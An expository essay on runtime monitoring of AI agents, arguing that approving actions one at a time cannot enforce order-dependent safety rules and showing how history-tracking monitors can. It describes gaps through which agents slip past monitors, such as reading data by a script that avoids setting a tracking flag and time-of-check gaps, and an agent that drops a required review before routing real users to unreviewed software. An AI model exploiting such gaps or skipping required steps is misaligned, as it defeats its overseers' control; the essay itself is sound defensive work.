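# Why the safety of an action sequence cannot be checked one action at a time

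## Actions, traces and the two kinds of requirement

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as opening files, running code and sending messages. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. A common way to control an agent is to have a person or another program approve each action before it takes effect. This can catch an action that is harmful by itself, such as a command to delete a customer database. But some harms arise only from several actions together, and an approver checking them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

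In the 1970s, computer scientists began developing a theory that bears on how much approving single actions can establish about the whole sequence. They wanted to prove properties of concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side. Computer security researchers later used the theory to work out which policies one piece of software can impose on another.

The question matters more now that agents work alone for long stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve every action. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The most experienced users turned off manual approval entirely in over 40% of their sessions.

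### The office agent

Suppose an office agent can Read a confidential file, Send a message to someone outside, or do Other work, which covers everything else. It must never Send after a Read. The example comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which suggested that a system running other people's code might impose such a policy to stop information from leaking.

Reading a confidential file and sending a message are routine office tasks, and each is harmless alone. Together they are dangerous only when the Read comes first, because an agent that Sends and then Reads has leaked nothing. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting violations by language-model agents, gives nearly the same example, in which reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email is a data leak.

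The office rule is cruder than the harm it is meant to prevent. It ignores what messages contain, so it forbids even a lunch invitation if the agent has Read something that morning. Real approvers usually have more information. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) models tool-using agents whose actions carry data, so an email comes with its recipient and text. An approver who spots a password in the text can stop that leak without knowing what the agent did before. A paraphrase of the confidential file may give no such clue. The example leaves out the data so that only the order of actions matters.

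Schneider points out that this simple rule captures the intended requirement only if "Send" covers every way of getting a message out, including ways deep inside the system. The same is true of "Read".

### Traces and trace properties

A trace is the sequence of actions and observations in one run of an agent. *SafetyDrift* writes it as a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where each observation o is the result of the action before it. The traces in its experiments typically had 2 to 25 steps. The office rule doesn't depend on observations, so a trace of the office agent can list only its actions: Other, Read, Other, Send. A prefix is the part of a trace that has happened so far, such as "Other, Read" in that list.

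The definitions below come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) and are simplest if every trace is infinite. Real runs stop, so Alpern and Schneider let a finished run repeat its last state forever. We can likewise pretend that the office agent does Other work forever after it finishes. *Defining Liveness* builds its sequences from program states rather than actions, but Schneider later remarked that actions, states or pairs of the two would all work.

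A trace property is a set of allowed traces. For example, "Never Send after a Read" is the set of all traces in which no Send comes anywhere after a Read. An agent satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set, so one can decide whether a trace is acceptable by examining that trace alone. Most rules that people write for agents are trace properties, but some requirements, such as a ban on any flow of information from one variable to another, concern how different traces compare.

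### What a verdict can depend on

An approver is the person, model or program that approves or rejects a proposed action, or scores it. A monitor is a mechanism that reads a run as it unfolds and may block the next action. One program can do both jobs. The information used to reach the verdict is what matters for the theory.

The rules that use the least information base their verdict only on the proposed action. Such a rule gives the same verdict on Send at every step of every run.

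A rule may also depend on the currently visible state, such as which documents are open on the agent's screen. Whether this helps depends on what the state records. The approver has grounds to refuse a Send if the confidential file is still open when the agent proposes it, but if the agent has closed the file, the screen may look the same as if no Read had occurred. Rules that use the visible state and rules that use only the action are both memoryless, because neither keeps anything from the past beyond what the present state contains.

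The rule with the most input uses the whole prefix as well as the proposed action. Ray defines a gate for AI agents that receives the history of actions that took effect, the proposed action, and scores from one or more judges, then allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another. The history omits blocked actions because they changed nothing. One of Ray's example policies for an email and payments assistant forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, which has the same form as the office rule. An approver with the whole prefix can check this policy trivially by searching the record for a revocation.

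The line between state and history is partly a design choice. A programmer can record in the visible state that an agent has Read, and a rule that depends only on state and action can then use that fact. So whether an approver's "context" is enough to apply a rule depends on which facts about the past it preserves.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport first described the two kinds of requirement in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing does not happen, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. These definitions are imprecise, since one can describe the absence of a good thing as a bad thing. Alpern and Schneider made them precise by asking whether a violation can be repaired.

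If a bad thing happens during a run, they reasoned, there is an identifiable point at which it happens, and nothing that comes later undoes it. So a trace property P is a safety property when every trace that violates P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. Write σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and β for an infinite continuation:

P is a safety property if every trace σ that is not in P has a finite prefix σ[..i] such that σ[..i]β is not in P for any continuation β.

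A prefix of this kind is called a bad prefix. The office rule is a safety property, and "Other, Read, Other, Send" is a bad prefix for it because the agent has already Sent after a Read, whatever it does next. "Other, Read" is not a bad prefix, since the agent can still follow the rule by doing only Other work from then on. A library's rule never to lend the same copy of a book to two people at once is also a safety property. Once the library has broken that rule, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

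*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives an even simpler example. Suppose a sequence of digits must consist entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s. Every violating sequence contains 01 or 10, and the first such pair completes a bad prefix. The violation is the change from one digit to the other, since either digit is allowed by itself.

Liveness reverses the condition. Here no prefix is ever beyond repair:

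P is a liveness property if, for every finite prefix α, there is some continuation β such that αβ is in P.

"The agent eventually files the report" is a liveness property, as Alpern and Schneider define the term. Even after a year without a report, the agent could still file it the next day. A trace in which the report never appears violates the requirement, but the violation doesn't occur at any particular moment, so an observer who has watched only a finite part of the run can never be certain that the agent has failed.

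Both definitions concern continuations in the set of traces, whether or not the agent can produce them. Even if the agent has lost the only copy of the report, the prefix still counts as repairable as long as the set contains a continuation in which the agent files the report.

Combining two safety properties always gives another safety property, but combining two liveness properties may not give a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the agent only Reads" and "from some point on, the agent only does Other work" are both liveness properties, since either could still come true after any prefix. No trace satisfies both, so their combination is not a liveness property.

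### Splitting a mixed requirement

Many requirements belong to neither class. Alpern and Schneider give the example of total correctness, which combines a safety property, that the program never finishes with a wrong result, and a liveness property, that it finishes. Similarly, suppose a client is waiting for news, so the office agent must Send at least once but still never Send after a Read. The prohibition is a safety property, and the duty to Send is a liveness property.

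Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any trace property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. S consists of P plus every trace that violates P but has no prefix that rules P out. The liveness property L contains all traces except the ones added to P to form S, so the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P.

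We still have to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix has a continuation in L. Alpern and Schneider do this with topology, treating safety properties as closed sets and liveness properties as dense ones, but an elementary argument also works. If some continuation of a prefix is in P, it is also in L, because L contains all of P. If no continuation is in P, then every continuation is outside S and therefore in L, because L contains everything outside S.

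Alpern and Schneider do not discuss the waiting client, but their construction splits its combined requirement somewhat differently from the obvious way. If the agent Reads before it has Sent anything, it still owes the client a message but may no longer send one, so no continuation can satisfy the combined requirement. The safety part S therefore forbids Reading before the first Send as well as Sending after a Read. The only trace that satisfies S but fails the combined requirement is the one in which the agent does Other work for ever, and L excludes only that trace. The obvious split is equally correct, since its two parts intersect in the same set, but it does not show that adding a duty can turn a prefix that the prohibition alone would allow into a bad one.

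Many requirements can be split mechanically into a safety part and a liveness part. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to do this with deterministic Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read an infinite sequence and accept it if they pass through certain marked states infinitely often. To get the safety part, one deletes every state from which the machine can no longer reach a marked state, then marks all the remaining states. The resulting machine can reject a sequence only by getting stuck, which happens at a definite step. To get the liveness part, one makes the same deletions and adds a marked state. The machine moves to this new state whenever it would have got stuck, and stays there. It therefore never gets stuck, and it can reach a marked state from any of its states.

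Safety and liveness properties are proved and enforced differently. To prove that a program has a safety property, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof also needs a measure of remaining work that cannot keep decreasing forever. A monitor that can only observe and block actions can enforce only safety properties.

### "Safety property" is a technical term

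A safety property, on Alpern and Schneider's definition, is a requirement whose every violation shows at some finite point. The definition does not depend on harm, whereas in ordinary speech a safety requirement is one whose violation may hurt somebody. "First come, first served" is a safety property, although breaking it does little harm in most queues. "A nurse eventually answers every alarm" is a liveness property, although patients may die if it fails.

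A small change of wording can move a requirement from one class to the other. If the hospital demands an answer within two minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because once an alarm has rung unanswered for longer than that, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider similarly notes that a fixed maximum waiting time for a shared resource is a safety property, while a requirement only that nobody waits for ever is not.

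The office rule is a safety property in the technical sense, because any breach of it is visible at the step where the agent Sends. If the file matters, the rule is also a safety requirement in the ordinary sense. It is a fair test of approval one action at a time, because the form of the requirement would not explain an approval rule's failure on it.

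## What a memoryless approval rule cannot see

An approver that looks only at the proposed action gives that action the same verdict every time, so its rule amounts to a set M of allowed actions. It permits a sequence exactly when every action in the sequence belongs to M.

The list may be long and complicated. An action can include its details, so an email to a colleague and the same email to a stranger count as different actions with different verdicts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes "call checks", which restrict an agent's tool calls and their arguments, from history-based checks, which represent what the agent did earlier. Some of the call checks it covers also track budgets, so they keep some information from earlier calls. A call check that keeps no such information is still a list, even if its conditions on the arguments are complex.

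### Reordering, repeating and splicing

If the rule permits a trace, every action in that trace is in M. So the rule also permits the same actions in any order, with any of them repeated or left out. If it permits two traces, it also permits any start of one followed by any end of the other, because all of those actions are in M.

Conversely, any non-empty set of finite traces that contains all splices of its members is the set permitted by some list. Cutting one trace at its end and another at its start gives a splice that joins the two whole traces. Other cuts keep only the beginning or only the end of a trace, and two such cuts can isolate any single action. The set therefore contains every sequence of the actions that occur in its traces, which is exactly the set that a list of those actions permits. So a memoryless rule of this kind can enforce a requirement without error only if splicing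 two acceptable traces never produces an unacceptable one.

An approver that sees the last few steps does somewhat better. *Abstract Characterizations*, a chapter on formal languages, gives the general result for rules that check n consecutive symbols at a time. Two sequences that such a rule permits can still be spliced into a third that it permits, but only where the n − 1 symbols before the cut are the same in both. Suppose the office agent's approver sees the proposed action and the five before it. A Read followed by five steps of Other work is safe, and so is a Send after five steps of Other work. After those five steps, the approver sees the same history in both runs, so if it allows both, it also allows a Read, five steps of Other work and then a Send. With a wider window, the agent only has to do more steps of Other work before the Send.

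Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, arranged monitors by how much of the past they retain. Monitors with a single internal state, which Fong calls memoryless, are at the bottom. Fong proved that a monitor that can make every distinction another can, and at least one more, can enforce every policy the other can and some it cannot, so memoryless monitors are the weakest class.

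### The harms that get through

Each way of rearranging a permitted trace corresponds to a kind of harm.

The office rule is about wrong order. An approver that permits Send, Read must also permit Read, Send, although only the second leaks anything.

In a forbidden combination, two actions are harmful together in either order. Fong's example is the Chinese Wall policy, which stops a consultant from working with the confidential files of two competing companies. A consultant may open either company's file if they have not opened the other's, but a list that allows both files lets the same consultant open both.

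Repeating an action too many times can also do harm. Suppose a customer-service agent is allowed to refund an order only once. A memoryless rule that allows the refund at all will allow it any number of times.

A fourth kind of harm is omission. Schneider mentions a possible policy for electronic commerce that rules out runs in which a customer pays for a service and the seller never provides it. A list that allows both Charge and Deliver also allows the trace with Deliver left out. Unlike the other harms, omission may give the approver no action to refuse, because the agent proposes an acceptable Charge and then never proposes Deliver.

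### What the office rule costs

None of these works counts the traces a memoryless rule gets wrong, but the count is simple for the office agent. Its three possible actions, Read (R), Send (S) and Other (O), give 3³ = 27 traces of length three. Seven of them break the safety rule: RSR, RSS, RSO, RRS, ROS, ORS and SRS. The other 20 are safe.

A memoryless rule that never permits a violation can't allow both Read and Send, since it would then permit Read followed by Send. It can allow at most two of the three actions, and so at most 2³ = 8 traces. It reaches this maximum by allowing either Read and Other, so the agent never writes to anyone, or Send and Other, so the agent never opens the file. Every such rule blocks at least 12 safe traces, including the trace Send, Read, Other.

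If the rule must instead never block a safe trace, it has to allow all three actions, because each occurs in some safe trace. It then permits all 27 traces, including the seven violations. Fong proved a general version of this for monitors that treat certain histories as the same and allow an action whenever the policy would allow it after at least one of them. Such a monitor permits every trace the policy permits, and it enforces the policy correctly if and only if it permits no others. Treating all of the office agent's histories as the same increases the number of permitted traces from 20 to 27.

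For traces of length n, we can count the safe ones by where the first Read comes. If there is no Read, every step is Send or Other, which gives 2ⁿ traces. If the first Read is at step k, each of the k − 1 steps before it is Send or Other, and each of the n − k steps after it is Read or Other. That gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻¹ traces, whatever k is, and k can take n values. So

number of safe traces = 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ = (n + 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹.

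When n is at least 2, a memoryless rule that never permits a violation permits at most 2ⁿ traces. There are (n + 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ safe traces in total, so the rule permits at most 2/(n + 2) of them.

| Length | All traces | Safe traces | Most that a list without violations permits | Share of safe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 8 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 243 | 112 | 32 | 2/7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 6,144 | 1,024 | 1/6 |
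| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 11,534,336 | 1,048,576 | 1/11 |

At length ten, the list that allows everything lets through 52,905 violations.

These shares give every trace equal weight, so they don't predict how much of an agent's real work a list would block. Either list blocks nearly everything the agent does if its usual job is to write to a client and then open the confidential file, but may block very little if the agent almost never needs to do both.

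How many safe traces a memoryless rule blocks also depends on the pattern. Suppose Refund and Other are the only actions. Under the refund rule, n + 1 traces of length n are safe: the one with no refund and the n with a single refund. A list of permitted actions must leave out Refund to prevent a second refund, so it permits only the trace with no refund.

### Randomizing the verdict

An approver can make the leak rarer by refusing at random, but it then blocks the harmless order just as often. Suppose it allows Read with probability p and Send with probability q, with an independent draw each time. Then the leak (Read, Send) and the harmless order (Send, Read) each get through with probability pq. If it allows each action half the time, both traces get through a quarter of the time.

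To rule out the leak, the approver must set p or q to zero. It then never allows at least one action, and the expected number of length-three traces it approves is again at most 8.

Tolerating a small risk is less safe than it looks if the agent can ask again. An approver that keeps no record of its refusals decides at random again on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. If it allows Send half the time, an agent that tries ten times has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being allowed at least once.

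The approver could instead toss a coin once, at the start of the run, to choose one of the two safe lists, and use that list throughout. It would then never permit a leak. But each list permits only 8 of the 20 safe traces, so the average is still 8, and both lists block Send, Read, Other.

### A deployment with and without a review

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a pair of traces closer to the work that agents now do. An agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic, meaning real users, to the selected version. It must not send real users to unreviewed software. The two traces are:

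- select the unreviewed version, record a review, route production traffic
- select the unreviewed version, route production traffic

All three actions are on the list of allowed actions, and both traces end with routing the traffic. That action is right in the first trace but wrong in the second, where the agent has revised its plan to drop the review and count the job as finished once production responds. A check on the finished run would find the fault, but only after the traffic had moved.

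The bad trace is the good one with an action left out, so any list of approved actions that permits the good trace also permits the bad one. Here somebody could still block the routing, because the review had to come first. With Schneider's undelivered service, there may be no comparable action to block.

Zhu and Wang also prove a lemma about lists in general. Take two actions, a and b, and a policy that permits doing nothing, doing a alone or doing b alone, but forbids a followed by b. A rule based only on the current action and a fixed list must treat b the same way whether or not a has already happened. If it blocks b, it rejects the harmless trace b. If it allows b, it permits the forbidden trace ab, because it must also allow a. So no such rule can be safe and also permit every harmless single action. The lemma establishes that such policies exist, which Zhu and Wang describe as a standard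 result. Of 48 workflows they built to contain faults of this and related kinds, an allowlist let 33 reach a forbidden state.

Allowlists can also fail because single requests are hard to judge, which is a separate problem. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved that no algorithm can block all the programs that behave like a given dangerous program while blocking no others. Approving a fixed set of tools doesn't solve this if one of them is an interpreter, since the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data. The office agent's approver, by contrast, can tell what each action is and still has no good list to choose. Franco and Gershenson also show that limiting program size and running time makes a perfect filter possible for a suitably limited notion of danger, but the office agent's approver has no good list even when traces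 are only two actions long.

### When the current state is enough

Suppose the approver sees the current state as well as the action. We write v(h) for what is visible after a history h, such as the contents of the agent's screen. Two safe histories need different verdicts if the agent could propose the same action after either, and that action is acceptable after one but completes a violation after the other. For example, "Other" and "Read" need different verdicts because of Send.

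A rule that depends only on the visible state and the proposed action can enforce a safety property without error exactly when any two safe histories that end in the same visible state require the same verdict on each proposed action. If an action should be approved after one history and blocked after the other, the rule gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

To prove this, first suppose that two such histories lead to the same visible state. The rule must give the same verdict after both, so one of its verdicts is wrong. Now suppose that no such pair exists, and let the rule allow an action in a visible state whenever the action is acceptable after some safe history that leads to that state. The action is then acceptable after every safe history that leads there and in which the agent could propose it, so the rule makes no mistake at any step. Unsafe histories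 don't matter, because a rule that works never lets the agent reach one.

Control theorists use a similar condition, called observability, for supervisors that can block some events in a machine but don't see all of them. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, restate the basic theorem that some supervisor can achieve a specification without getting the machine stuck exactly when the specification is controllable and observable. Controllability concerns events the supervisor cannot prevent. Observability requires that histories which look alike to the supervisor permit the same next steps. Their supervisor can remember everything it has observed, whereas a memoryless approver has only the present state. More histories therefore look alike to the approver, which makes its version of the condition harder to meet.

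An approver can enforce the office rule by tracking only whether a Read has occurred. Suppose the file system keeps a flag that is off at first, turns on at the first Read and stays on. The approver always allows Read and Other, but allows Send only while the flag is off. This rule permits all 20 safe traces of length three and none of the seven violations.

Changing how the system describes actions could achieve the same effect. If it reported a Send that follows a Read as a separate action, "Send after Read", a plain list would be enough. Fong makes a related point about monitors that remember which events have occurred but not their order. If each event is labeled with its position in the sequence, such a monitor can enforce every policy that a monitor with a full record could enforce without the labels. The claim that an approver looks "only at the action" therefore means little unless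 we specify what the description of an action contains.

### Hidden and stale flags

The flag stops working if the agent can Read in a way that doesn't set it. For example, if only the file-opening tool sets the flag, the agent can run a script that copies the confidential text into its notes without setting it. The approver then can't distinguish this run from one with a harmless script, although the two need different verdicts on the next Send. The flag also fails if it resets between sessions while the agent's notes survive. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that history-based methods enforce dependencies between calls "when the monitor observes them", and that checks on tool calls may miss some of the paths by which a program acts.

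A flag that is correct when the approver checks it can also be out of date by the time an action runs. Suppose the agent proposes a Read and a Send together, and the approver approves both while the flag is off. The Read runs first and turns the flag on, but the Send has already been approved.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises for agents that restart jobs, delete files or change access rights. Copies of a database lag behind, a request can time out even though it went through, and other people or programs change the same resource.

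An approver could refuse to act whenever anything has changed since the check, but this can block harmless actions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a saved copy of some data that an agent has found valid and is about to put into use. An audit update and a failed validation both change the copy's version number, but only the failed validation makes the copy unsafe to use. A check on the version number alone stops the agent in both cases. They propose instead checking the facts that decide whether the action is acceptable, at the moment the agent writes. For the office agent, that means reading the flag as the message goes out, so that no Read can come between the check and the sending.

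*Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a language model to examine every ordered pair of an agent's tools and label those in which the first tool checks something that could change before the second uses it. A monitor then stops any call that would complete a labeled pair. The system also fuses some pairs into a single tool, which leaves no gap between the two steps and lets an approver judge them together as one action.

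### Why not just forbid the risky action?

The office could prevent the leak by simply forbidding Send. Schneider points out that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but it may rule out harmless runs, and in the extreme case it permits no runs at all. The 2/(n + 2) above already accounts for forbidding Send, which is one of the two best lists.

Taking an ability away from an agent is sometimes the right choice. An agent that only summarizes files for its user does not need to write to outsiders, and removing that ability is simpler and more reliable than tracking what the agent has read. This applies the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its task requires.

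When the work needs both actions, it is hard to say which is risky, since each is harmless alone. In Zhu and Wang's example, forbidding the agent to route traffic would also stop it from deploying reviewed software. A rule that can't count can forbid the second refund only by forbidding the first too. If ten competing banks are clients of one consultancy, the Chinese Wall policy lets each consultant work for whichever bank they start with, while a single list of permitted clients for all consultants can include only one of the banks.

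Asking a person to confirm each Send is less drastic than forbidding Send, but the person needs to know whether the agent has already Read the file. If the confirmation screen shows only the outgoing message and the person has no other record of the run, they are also applying a memoryless rule.

A better version of the objection is to use a separate list for each task, so that an agent analyzing files can Read and an agent handling correspondence can Send. This blocks less useful work than one list for everything, though it still blocks any single task that needs a Send followed by a Read. It is also safe only if the tasks are kept apart. If the agent Reads the confidential file during an analysis task and keeps its notes for a later correspondence task, it can leak the file while following both lists. To prevent that, the office must either erase the notes between tasks or keep a record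 that the agent has Read.

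## Turning a rule about sequences into a check at each step

The flag that enforces the office rule is one case of a method that works for every safety property. The monitor keeps a record of the past, updates it at each step, and uses it to check the proposed action. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that this always works because safety properties are exactly the requirements of the form "at every step, the prefix so far satisfies P", where P is a condition on finite prefixes. So at each step the monitor only has to check whether the prefix, including the proposed action, satisfies P. Rules differ in how much of the past the monitor has to keep for this check.

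### Variables that only record

The flag is a history variable, an extra variable that records past actions without changing what the program does. Researchers have used such variables since the 1970s to prove properties of parallel programs. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a shared variable x, which starts at 0. x ends at 2, but a proof that treats each process separately can't show this, because nothing in it records whether the other process has already acted. Now let each process also change a variable of its own from 0 to 1 when it adds. Between additions, x always equals the sum of the two new variables. Both of these end at 1, so x ends at 2. Deleting the new variables doesn't affect x, so the result also holds for the original program.

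Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, set out general conditions under which an added record is harmless. If s is the program's original state and h is the record, the enlarged program's state is the pair (s, h). The main conditions are:

- The starting pairs have the same first parts as the original starting states.
- Whenever the enlarged program moves from (s, h) to (s′, h′), either the original program could have moved from s to s′ or s has not changed.
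- Whenever the original program could move from s to s′, the enlarged one can make the same move from every pair (s, h), with some new record h′.

They proved that adding such a variable leaves the program's externally visible behavior unchanged. The office flag meets all three conditions as long as nobody acts on it, so recording it does not restrict the agent. The restriction comes entirely from the approver refusing a Send because the flag is on. That refusal breaks the last condition, since the original agent could have performed that Send.

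Abadi and Lamport also proved that a state machine can generate any safety property. Their machine records the whole prefix and takes a step only if the lengthened prefix is the start of some allowed trace. A full transcript is therefore always enough to check a safety property at each step. But the transcript grows with every action, and checking the office rule requires almost none of it.

### The office rule as a two-state machine

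Schneider describes rules of this kind with a security automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and changes state according to a transition function. If the function gives no next state for an action, the automaton rejects the trace. The automaton for the office rule starts in the state "no Read yet":

| Current state | Read | Other | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Read yet | move to "Read done" | stay | stay |
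| Read done | stay | stay | reject |

The trace Send, Read, Other is safe. The automaton stays in "no Read yet" after the Send, moves to "Read done" at the Read, and stays there after the Other. It accepts the trace because every action had a transition. On the unsafe trace Other, Read, Other, Send, it also moves to "Read done" at the Read, but that state has no transition for the final Send, so the automaton rejects the trace.

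To enforce the rule, Schneider runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. Otherwise the enforcement mechanism stops the program, so the forbidden Send never happens. The mechanism can skip any action that would leave the automaton's state unchanged, which saves a lot of work when most actions are irrelevant to the rule.

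### Pairing the automaton with the environment

The automaton tracks only what matters to the rule, while the agent's environment has a state of its own. The product of the two is a single machine whose states are pairs (e, q), with e the state of the environment and q the state of the automaton. If action a takes the environment from e to e′, the product moves

(e, q) → (e′, δ(q, a)),

where δ is the automaton's transition function. Wherever δ has no next state, we add one called "violated", which the automaton never leaves. The second part of the pair is then "violated" exactly when the run so far contains a bad prefix. A requirement on whole traces has become a requirement on single states: never enter a pair whose second part is "violated".

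Suppose the office agent's screen shows whether the confidential file is open or closed. The agent starts in the pair (closed, no Read yet). A Read takes it to (open, Read done), and closing the file, which counts as Other work, takes it to (closed, Read done). A Send from the starting pair is harmless, but a Send from (closed, Read done) leads to (closed, violated). The screen shows a closed file before either Send, but an approver that sees the pair can allow the harmless Send and refuse the other, using only the current pair and the proposed action.

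The product also simplifies proofs because we do not have to consider traces. To show that an agent under this approver never breaks the rule, we check that the starting pair is not bad and that no approved action leads from a good pair to a bad one.

### Writing the rule as a formula

Drawing automata by hand gets tedious for longer rules. Past-time temporal logic lets people write a rule as a formula instead, which a program then turns into a monitor. It has operators such as:

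- "once F": F holds now or held at some earlier step
- "always in the past F": F holds now and held at every earlier step
- "F since G": G held at some step up to now, and F has held at every step after that one

In this notation, the office rule requires that at every step, if the action is Send, then "once Read" is false.

"Since" is useful for permissions that can lapse. In the software deployment example, the agent must record a review before it routes real users to a new version. If it selects a different version after the review, the review no longer covers what it is about to deploy. The formula "(not Select) since Review" is true exactly when the agent has recorded a review and has not selected a version since.

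Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), gave an algorithm that produces a monitor from any formula of this kind. It relies on the fact that each operator's value depends only on the present step and on its own value one step earlier:

- "once F" is true now if F is true now, or "once F" was true a step ago.
- "always in the past F" is true now if F is true now and "always in the past F" was true a step ago.
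- "F since G" is true now if G is true now, or if F is true now and "F since G" was true a step ago.

For an agent subject to both the office rule and the deployment rule, a monitor needs two stored bits:

```
read_done = false
reviewed  = false

for each proposed action a:
    new_read_done = (a is Read) or read_done
    new_reviewed  = (a is Review) or (a is not Select and reviewed)

    if a is Send and new_read_done:       block a
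    else if a is Route and not new_reviewed:  block a
    else:
        run a
        read_done = new_read_done
        reviewed  = new_reviewed
```

The bits change only when an action runs, so a blocked action leaves the record unchanged. Havelund and Roşu, who were testing NASA software, had their monitor report violations instead of blocking actions. At each step, their algorithm computes the value of every part of a formula, starting with the innermost parts. Checking a trace takes time proportional to its length multiplied by the size of the formula. The memory needed depends only on the formula, and after optimization it is one bit for each temporal operator. One of their example formulas has nine parts but needs only three bits kept from one step to the next.

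### How much memory a rule needs

A monitor can store the same record for two histories if it will never need to tell them apart. Under the Myhill-Nerode equivalence relation from automata theory, two such histories h and h′ are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the traces hw and h′w are either both safe or both violations. The minimum number of monitor states, not counting "violated", is the number of equivalence classes among the safe histories.

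A monitor with fewer states than there are classes of equivalent histories would reach the same state after two histories that are not equivalent. It would then give the same verdicts after both, even on a continuation that is safe after only one of them. One state per class is enough, because two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same action is added to both, so the current class and the action determine the next class.

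The monitor must distinguish two histories if some sequence of further actions is acceptable after one but not the other, even when both allow the same next action. For example, if an agent may Send at most three messages, the next Send is acceptable whether it has sent none or one, but three more Sends are acceptable only if it has sent none.

| Rule | What the record holds | Classes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
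| Never Send after a Read | Whether a Read has occurred | 2 | 1 |
| At most k Sends | Number of Sends so far | k + 1 | log₂(k + 1), rounded up |
| Pay only payees already looked up, from a list of n | Which payees the agent has looked up | 2ⁿ | n |

For the limit of k Sends, take two histories with i and j Sends, where i < j ≤ k. Another k − i Sends are safe after the first history but exceed the limit after the second. For the payee rule, if the agent has looked up different sets of payees in two histories, some payee is in only one of the sets, and the agent may pay that payee after one history but not the other.

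A rule can have a huge number of classes and still take little memory to monitor. With 20 payees, the payee rule has 1,048,576 classes, too many to draw, but the monitor needs only 20 bits. Schneider recommends describing large automata through variables for this reason. A policy on access rights, for example, needs a set of users, a set of objects and a set of rights, rather than a separate state for every combination.

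Checking some safety properties can take an unlimited amount of memory. Schneider's example is a requirement that a variable always equal the sum of its earlier values, because that sum can grow without limit. The payee rule also needs unlimited memory if there is no fixed list of payees. Schneider argued in 2000 that real security policies need only modest storage, and he expected the same of policies written for particular applications.

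### Recording which events occurred, but not their order

Fong studied monitors, called shallow-history automata, that keep only the set of events that have occurred. They don't record the order of events or how often each one happened, so they store more than a memoryless monitor but less than one with the full history. They can enforce the office rule, the Chinese Wall policy and the payee rule.

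Fong also uses them to sort programs by what they do. A web browser needs network connections and an editor needs the user's files, but neither needs both. The monitor lets an unknown program either make connections or read the user's files, and once the program has done one, the monitor blocks the other. This is stricter than the office rule because it also forbids reading files after making a connection.

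To show what these monitors cannot do, Fong constructed a policy that allows four actions only in the order a, b, c, d or the order b, a, d, c. The next action must be c after a then b, but d after b then a. The monitor stores the same set {a, b} in both cases, so it has to allow both c and d each time, and it lets through the forbidden sequence a, b, d, c.

A monitor that records only the set of past actions has the same problem with more ordinary rules. If a user can grant access, revoke it and grant it again, a set containing Grant and Revoke does not show which came last. The monitor also cannot enforce a limit of two refunds, because the set is the same after one refund as after two.

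Monitors of this kind can enforce more policies if they can also delete events from the set. For example, a monitor can delete Grant when the user revokes access, and allow access only while Grant is in the set. Deletion can thus preserve some information about the order of events. But Fong proved that there is a policy no such monitor can enforce, whatever its rule for deleting. With two kinds of event, there are eight possible three-step histories but only four possible sets, so at least two histories must leave the monitor with the same set. Fong's policy allows a different number of further actions after each of the eight, but the monitor cannot distinguish those two.

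### Rules about particular orders and payees

Agents often deal with customers, files and orders that nobody listed in advance. First-order temporal logic can express rules about them by adding variables and phrases such as "for every" to temporal formulas. A rule can then require that, for every object o, the agent destroys o only after someone has approved destroying o.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules requiring approval before risky actions, such as deleting things, making payments or sending data out. They checked recorded runs of agents against these rules with MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic. In one run, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The search and the read produce no events, and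 the confirmation counts as an approval, so the rule allows the deletion. Under these general rules, an approval anywhere earlier in the run is enough. Stricter rules can require that the approval be for a particular object or come within the last 24 hours.

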